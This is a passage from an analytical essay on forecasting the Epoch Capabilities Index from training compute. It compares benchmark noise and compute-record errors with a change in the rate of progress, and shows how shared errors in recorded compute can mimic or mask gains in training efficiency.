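The ECI has been closer to its recent trend. Epoch AI found that the top score rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for other models. Extending the faster rate from GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 155 in December 2025 gives 169 for December 2026. *The Epoch Brief* put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Epoch AI had adopted its Bayesian method by then, which may account for some of the five-point difference. In April, traders on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index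 score in 2026?* considered 170–175 the most likely range, at 28%.

### Comparing the sources of error

These errors are easier to compare when compute and the ECI are on the same scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that, within three families of Meta's Llama models, capability rises by an average of about 0.39 of their units, or roughly 9 ECI points, for each tenfold increase in compute. That is close to the made-up slope of 10 in the eight-model example, where the forecast was 1.5 tenfold steps of compute beyond the newest model. If frontier compute grows 4.5-fold a year, developers would take about 2.3 years to go that far.

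The table combines results from that example with the ECI's change of trend, on the assumption that better methods, rather than more compute, cause the faster progress. The first two rows are standard deviations and the others are fixed shifts.

| Source of error | Assumed size | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark noise | 2 points | 2.1 points |
| Independent compute errors | 0.3 in every figure | 3.2 points |
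| Undetected bend in the curve | 0.5 in the quadratic coefficient | 4.6 points |
| Shared compute error | 0.5 in the two newest figures | 5.5 points |
| Changed rate of progress | 14 points a year instead of 6 | 18 points |

These numbers are strong evidence that input noise is secondary. The derivative-corrected interval in the eight-model example extended 7.5 points either side, so an 18-point shift would put the result far outside it. The corrected interval would reach 18 points only if the compute errors had a standard deviation of 0.86, a factor of seven in raw compute. A forecaster who assumed errors that large to cover a change of trend would get a wide interval for the wrong reason, and better compute records would make it too narrow again.

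For a model due soon, errors in compute can matter more than a change of trend. A change from 6 to 14 points a year adds only 2 points after three months. An error of 0.3 in the new model's compute shifts the forecast by nearly 3 points at the slope from the Llama models.

The best reply is that a shared compute error can itself look like a change of trend. Suppose the recorded log compute of models released at time t is too high by δ(t), and training efficiency has added e(t) to their effective log compute. At a given recorded figure, the average score is

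$$\beta_0 + \beta\,[x + e(t) - \delta(t)].$$

Analysts can infer only the difference between e and δ from scores and recorded compute. If they overestimate the newest models' compute by a factor of four, as Nesov may have done for Opus, those models' scores look about 5.5 ECI points too low for their recorded compute, and efficiency appears to have stalled. When the analysts correct the figures, efficiency appears to have jumped, although the models haven't changed.

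Missing compute has the opposite effect. If the recorded figures cover only pretraining and are half the true total, the newest models appear nearly 3 ECI points better than their compute would suggest. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, estimates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

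This reply works for forecasts based on compute, but it can't explain the acceleration in scores plotted against release date, because δ(t) doesn't affect those plots. Even on a plot against compute, a shared error would have to grow by 0.87 a year to produce an apparent change from 6 to 14 points a year. Analysts would have to underestimate the newest models' compute by a further factor of seven each year, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that they had been overestimating it.

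Shared errors still affect how much progress a forecaster attributes to compute, which matters if compute stops growing. Suppose the ECI rises by 14 points a year and recorded compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points, compute accounts for about 6 points a year and better methods for 8. If the error in the records grows over two years until they overstate compute by a factor of four, true growth was only about 2.2-fold a year, so compute accounts for about 3 points a year and better methods for 11. If compute then stayed constant for two years, a forecaster using the recorded figures would predict a rise of 16 points and one using the true figures would predict 22, although both had fitted the same scores.
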